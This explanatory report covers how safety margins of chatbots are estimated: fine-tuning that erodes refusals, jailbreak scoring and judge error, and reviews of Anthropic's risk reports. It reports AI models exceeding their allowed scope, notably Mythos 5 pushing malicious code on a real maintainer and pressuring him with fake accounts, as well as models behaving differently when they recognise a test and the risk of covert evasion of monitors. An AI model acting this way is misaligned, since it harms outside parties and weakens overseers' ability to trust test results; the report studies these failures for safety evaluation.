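Large gradients did the most damage to both models. VISAGE is itself an average of attack success rates around the fine-tuned model, so its agreement with attack success is less impressive than it looks. Large gradients might also do more damage simply because they move the weights further, so Bach and colleagues capped the gradients while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in turn. Capping lowered the average attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, whereas the rate was 10.2% when they selected examples near the median. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter in addition to the size of the steps.

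Selecting fine-tuning examples doesn't always protect safety well enough. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues tested the idea that harmless data breaks safety because a few examples conflict with it. They used two published methods to rank examples by how much their gradients conflict with safety, then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least conflicting ones. They also tested two versions of the model with extra refusal training. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 6.2% for the original model and 0% for the other two.

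| Model | Random 100 | Least conflicting 100, first method | Least conflicting 100, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra refusal examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra refusal examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing the least conflicting examples usually reduced the damage, but attack success was still above 52% every time. In one case, attack success was higher than with random examples. Removing the examples that look most dangerous at the start therefore doesn't reliably keep a model safe.

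The training was fairly aggressive, with five passes through the data. In a similar run on 100 examples, the original model's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 69% to 55%, so a developer would probably have noticed a problem. LoRA did much less damage at first, leaving the original model with an attack success rate of 2.4% after 100 examples, but the rate reached 44.8% after 5,000.

Guo and colleagues also measured how the safety curvature changed. Refusal training had reduced the largest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers, which would make the radius about ten times larger with the same slack. But the model with the most refusal training still broke after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Part of the flattening may have come from more confident refusals, as in the two-choice example. Fine-tuning also raised the safety curvature in part of the last layer by a factor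 of 11.2, enough to shrink the radius there to less than a third of its previous size. A radius calculated before fine-tuning can be out of date after 100 examples.

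## Checking an estimate and stating what it supports

Nobody knows the true margin of a large chatbot, so testers can't check an estimate against it. They can only look for results that would prove the estimate wrong. An estimate can pass every such check and still be wrong for the model people use.

### Checks that can prove an estimate wrong

On a small enough problem, a program can check an estimate by trying every change. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a prompt of five, there are 98,505 ways to replace one or two tokens. If a certificate covers up to two replacements and any of these changes breaks the property, either the proof or the software is wrong. If an attack program finds a failure only after replacing three tokens when replacing two would be enough, its search is too weak. A method that passes these checks may still fail on a larger problem. For example, the intervals around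 Xie and Alanwar's rotating pair are reasonable after one step but useless after 50.

Testers can also withhold an attack from the people making the estimate, as AISI did with its secret attack on Che and colleagues' models. If the attack succeeds, it disproves a claim that no attack within the same budget works, but the claim could still be false if the attack fails. The attack is no longer a useful test once the developer has trained the model to resist it.

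Planted failures test whether a method can find a problem that is there. Someone trains copies of the model to misbehave on triggers that the testers don't know. Suppose the testers find 18 of 20 planted failures, a detection rate of 90% (95% interval 68% to 99%), and then find nothing in the real model. If they had estimated a 10% chance of such a failure beforehand, their estimate should now be about 1%. But natural failures may be harder to find than planted ones, and with a detection rate of 30%, the estimate would fall only to about 7%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses evidence from training processes designed to produce misbehaviour, and concludes only that severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

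Outside testers can find failures that the developer missed and point out conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. In a March review of Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had not caught in its alignment assessment. But outside testers see only what the developer shows them, and readers of their reports may see even less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

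Incidents after release can show that an estimated failure rate was too low. If a developer forecasts one failure per million queries and finds ten in the first million, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, because ten or more failures would occur only about once in nine million times if it were correct. Finding no incidents is weaker evidence, because monitoring can miss failures. If there were ten failures and monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each, the developer would miss all ten 35% of the time.

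Even a large search can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests, which found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which Anthropic found while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. These incidents happened during testing, but a search of conversations after release could miss incidents in the same way.

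### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

Suppose 0.01% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers. Out of a million answers, 100 are harmful. Even if the judge catches all 100, it also flags about 1,000 safe ones. The measured failure rate is then 0.11%, 11 times the true rate, and about 91% of the flagged answers are safe.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let q be the share of answers that the judge flags, s the share of harmful answers it catches and f its false-alarm rate. Then

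$$q = sp + f(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

This correction requires a very accurate value of f. If the tester estimates f from 20 false alarms in 20,000 safe answers, the 95% interval for f is about 0.06% to 0.15%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.05%. To reduce the standard error of this estimate of f to a tenth of the true failure rate, the tester would need about ten million answers already known to be safe.

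It takes much less work for people to read the 1,100 flagged answers. A reader who wrongly calls 1% of the false alarms harmful adds only about 10 to the true count of 100. But reading the flagged answers doesn't reveal harmful ones that the judge missed. If the judge catches only 80 of the 100, the other 20 are among nearly 999,000 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 1,000 of those has only about a 2% chance of including any of them. The tester can estimate the miss rate by adding known harmful answers to the sample, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of harm the tester thought to add.

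False alarms are less of a problem for attacks, because one harmful answer is enough to set an upper bound on the margin, and a person can check that answer by reading it.

### Scores that change between identical tests

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four jailbreak methods on five open models and asked the judge for ten verdicts on each answer. When they counted an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful", success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for one method, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge.

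The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. If a judge correctly flags a harmful answer 95% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Requiring ten flags in a row therefore discards many real successes along with the false alarms. Setting the temperature to zero makes the verdicts consistent, but the judge may then make the same mistake every time.

The sizes of these effects are also uncertain because the test set had only ten prompts. In one setup, the score varied by as much as 50 points between random seeds. Monteuuis and colleagues write in their introduction that raising the judge's temperature inflates success rates by up to 54 points, but their results show a fall of 54 points, from 86% to 32%. The test is good evidence that scores from a single verdict can be unstable, but not good evidence of how much other published scores should change.

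Fine-tuning can also make the measurement less stable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* ran the same 440 harmful requests five times on each model and found that scores generally varied more after fine-tuning. In the most extreme case, models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. Someone measuring how many training steps break a model should therefore repeat the run with several seeds and report the smallest number of steps, because an attacker can also try several seeds.

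Researchers at Canada's National Research Council have had different results on whether more fine-tuning does more damage. In the study with 440 requests, harmfulness kept rising or stayed high over five passes through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, found that harmfulness usually rose in the first two passes and then fell. The two studies used different models, data and judges, so each result could be right in its own setting.

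The choice between measuring compliance and measuring harm can also change the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same fine-tuned models both ways, and the two measures disagreed. This can happen when, as in the earlier study, a fine-tuned model complies with a request for hate speech but writes something essentially harmless. The judge in that study counted the response as a failure.

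### Prompts unlike those tested

Like a forecast, a measured failure rate can be far too low if the tests omit even a rare kind of prompt. If the rate on familiar prompts is at most u, and a share w of real prompts is unfamiliar, the overall failure rate could be as high as

$$(1-w)\,u + w$$

If 0.1% of real prompts are unfamiliar, this limit is at least 0.1%, however many familiar prompts the tester tries.

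Testing a model with direct questions can be a particularly poor guide to its behaviour on long tasks. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the task of breaking into a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without its usual hacking safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

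In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published by AISI in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, this time with simulated tools and no internet access. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

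Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they had said it would harm real people, so a test made up only of direct questions would have missed the failure. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

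Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to find out why the models did not try in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
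| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but it supports different predictions about the two models. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned obstacles, so it might attack in an exercise with fewer of them. The score for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early at the text length limit.

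These percentages don't predict how often the models would attack in ordinary hacking tests. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, which probably made the models more likely to take an unsanctioned route.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which can distort the result in either direction. It may attack more often than in real use if it treats the people in the exercise as simulated, or less often if it recognises that the exercise tests its alignment.

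Järviniemi and colleagues checked the models' reasoning for statements that the tool results were fabricated or that the scenario might be an alignment test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not reflect what it would do with real tools. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and also attacked much less, so the researchers can't tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

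A result with no failures supports much less if the model recognised most of the tests. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs. If those runs were independent, its attack rate in such exercises would be below 1% with 95% confidence. But if it had recognised the test in 270 runs and held back for that reason, only the other 30 would indicate how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the limit would rise to 9.5%. The true limit would be higher still, because the 300 runs were three repeats of 100 exercises and so not independent.

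Nobody can reliably measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases, but its reasoning had mentioned one in only 2%. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have recognised more tests than its reasoning mentioned.

A model's statement that its setting is simulated isn't a good reason to dismiss its bad behaviour. Mythos 5 made such statements about a real maintainer, often on weak grounds such as a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, a tool many human programmers use. In 0.76% of its real internal traffic, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as simulated.

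A certificate proves a property for every input in a set, so it holds whether or not the model would treat some of those inputs as tests. Sampled failure rates and the forecasts based on them lack this guarantee and can be wrong if the model behaves differently on inputs it treats as tests.

### What each method supports

The table compares the methods in this report. "None" in the confidence column means that the method gives no valid probability that its estimate is right, even if it has been accurate in tests.

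| Method | What it gives | System covered | Changes covered | Confidence | Main untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack search | Upper bound on the margin | The system attacked | The change found | Certain | The judge is right about the answer |
| Bound propagation | Lower bound on the margin | The exact network, so far only small ones | Every change up to the certified size | Certain | The software and its rounding are sound |
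| Randomized smoothing | Minimum score after a change | The smoothed detector or classifier | Usually a few replaced tokens | Often 99% per prompt | The detector recognises the harm |
| Repeated sampling | Limits on the failure probability | The model with its decoding settings | None, as the prompt is fixed | Usually 95% | The judge errs much less often than the model fails |
| Importance sampling or blended models | Estimate of a small failure probability | The model with its decoding settings | None, as the prompt is fixed | None | The less safe model fails in the same ways |
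| Exploring possible answers | Bounds on the failure probability | The model with its decoding settings | None, as the prompt is fixed | Certain | The judge is right about unfinished answers |
| Forecasting from a tail or curve | Estimate for more prompts or attempts | The model under the same conditions | More prompts or attempts of the same kind | None | The pattern continues |
| Estimating from internals | Estimate of a rare failure | So far, small or random networks | Inputs from a specified distribution | None | Parts of the network vary independently |
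| Fine-tuning attack | Upper bound on the training needed | The downloadable weights | The training run tried | Certain | The tampered model is still useful |
| Slopes or curvature | Rough distance to failure | The current model | Small changes near the starting point | None | The slope or curvature stays the same |

The results that hold with certainty also depend on someone specifying the property correctly. None of the methods can find a harm that the property leaves out.

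### A sample statement

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot called Larch-8B as downloadable weights and also runs it as an online service, with a randomized detector screening each request. After testing, the developer might publish this statement:

> The property we tested is that Larch-8B gives no usable help with making weapons. A classifier judged the model's answers to 300 harmful requests, and two people read every answer it flagged. When we attacked the chatbot without its detector, replacing up to five tokens made it comply with 264 of the 300 requests within 500 search steps. The smallest successful change replaced two tokens. For 240 of the requests, the detector would still flag at least 0.1% of noisy copies after any one-token replacement. We have 99% confidence that this holds for all 240 together. The online service checks ten copies of each request. We also drew 30,000 prompts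 at random from the service's traffic in March and found no violations. The failure rate on such prompts was therefore below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence, if the classifier missed nothing. It caught 190 of 200 harmful answers that we planted. Finally, we fine-tuned the downloadable weights with 40 combinations of settings. The fastest run made the model comply with half of the requests after 24 steps of 32 examples, and its score on a general exam fell from 60% to 58%.

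Readers can conclude that someone with the weights can make the model fail on most of the listed requests by changing a few words, or on half of them with a short training run. They can also conclude that the online service rarely failed on prompts like those in March. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful answers, the limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.1 in 10,000, or up to 110 failures a day at a million queries a day.

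The attack was on the chatbot and the certificate is for the detector, so together they don't show that the smallest margin is exactly two tokens. The search might have missed a one-token change that breaks the chatbot, and the detector might block the two-token change. Nobody attacked the chatbot and the detector together, so these results give no upper bound on the online service's margin.

The certificates don't show that the service blocks altered requests either. If only 0.1% of the noisy copies look harmful, checking ten copies will find a harmful-looking one about 1% of the time. We also don't know that the 36 unbroken requests are safe, because a longer or better search might break them.

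The sampled failure rate doesn't apply to harmful requests. If one prompt in 1,000 in March's traffic was harmful, the sample contained only about 30 such prompts. With no failures among 30, the failure rate on harmful requests could still be as high as 9.5%. The result also doesn't cover new uses of the service after March.

The 24 training steps are an upper bound, so an attacker with better examples might need fewer. The developer also can't multiply the separate results to get one overall risk. If the detector misses 1% of harmful requests and the chatbot complies with 1%, both fail on one in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. If the same requests get past both, both fail on 1%.

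### How the evidence fared in one safety case

Anthropic has had to combine incomplete evidence like this in its own safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but warned that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence isn't available before a release, or for a model that only the company's staff use.

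Anthropic's August 2026 report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable, unreleased model. Anthropic first argues that neither model is likely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without anyone noticing. It then argues that the known misbehaviour is unlikely to do great harm, that severe and widespread misalignment would probably have shown up in testing, and that monitoring would probably catch most other dangerous behaviour in time.

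Much of this depends on the claim about covert capabilities. A lack of severe cases in testing would be good evidence that there were few if the model couldn't hide misbehaviour, but a model that could hide it might produce the same test results whether or not it was dangerous. Anthropic lists the possibility of hidden misbehaviour among the report's limitations. It also lists the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities change suddenly as they grow.

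METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

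The reason for agreeing that risk is low matters because capabilities can change quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned and, if it is, a 0.1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a more capable model raises the second figure to 10%, the risk becomes 5%, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned. Evidence of limited capability therefore can't replace a measurement of how close aligned behaviour is to failing.

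Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during that process.

AISI's incident gives some support to their doubts that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had not reviewed AISI's transcripts when it published the August report. It later examined similar incidents of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues cite its finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of them, because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look acceptable. AISI's incident caused no serious harm, so it doesn't refute the claim that catastrophic risk was low.

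The argument from limited capability may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different part of the same safety case. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
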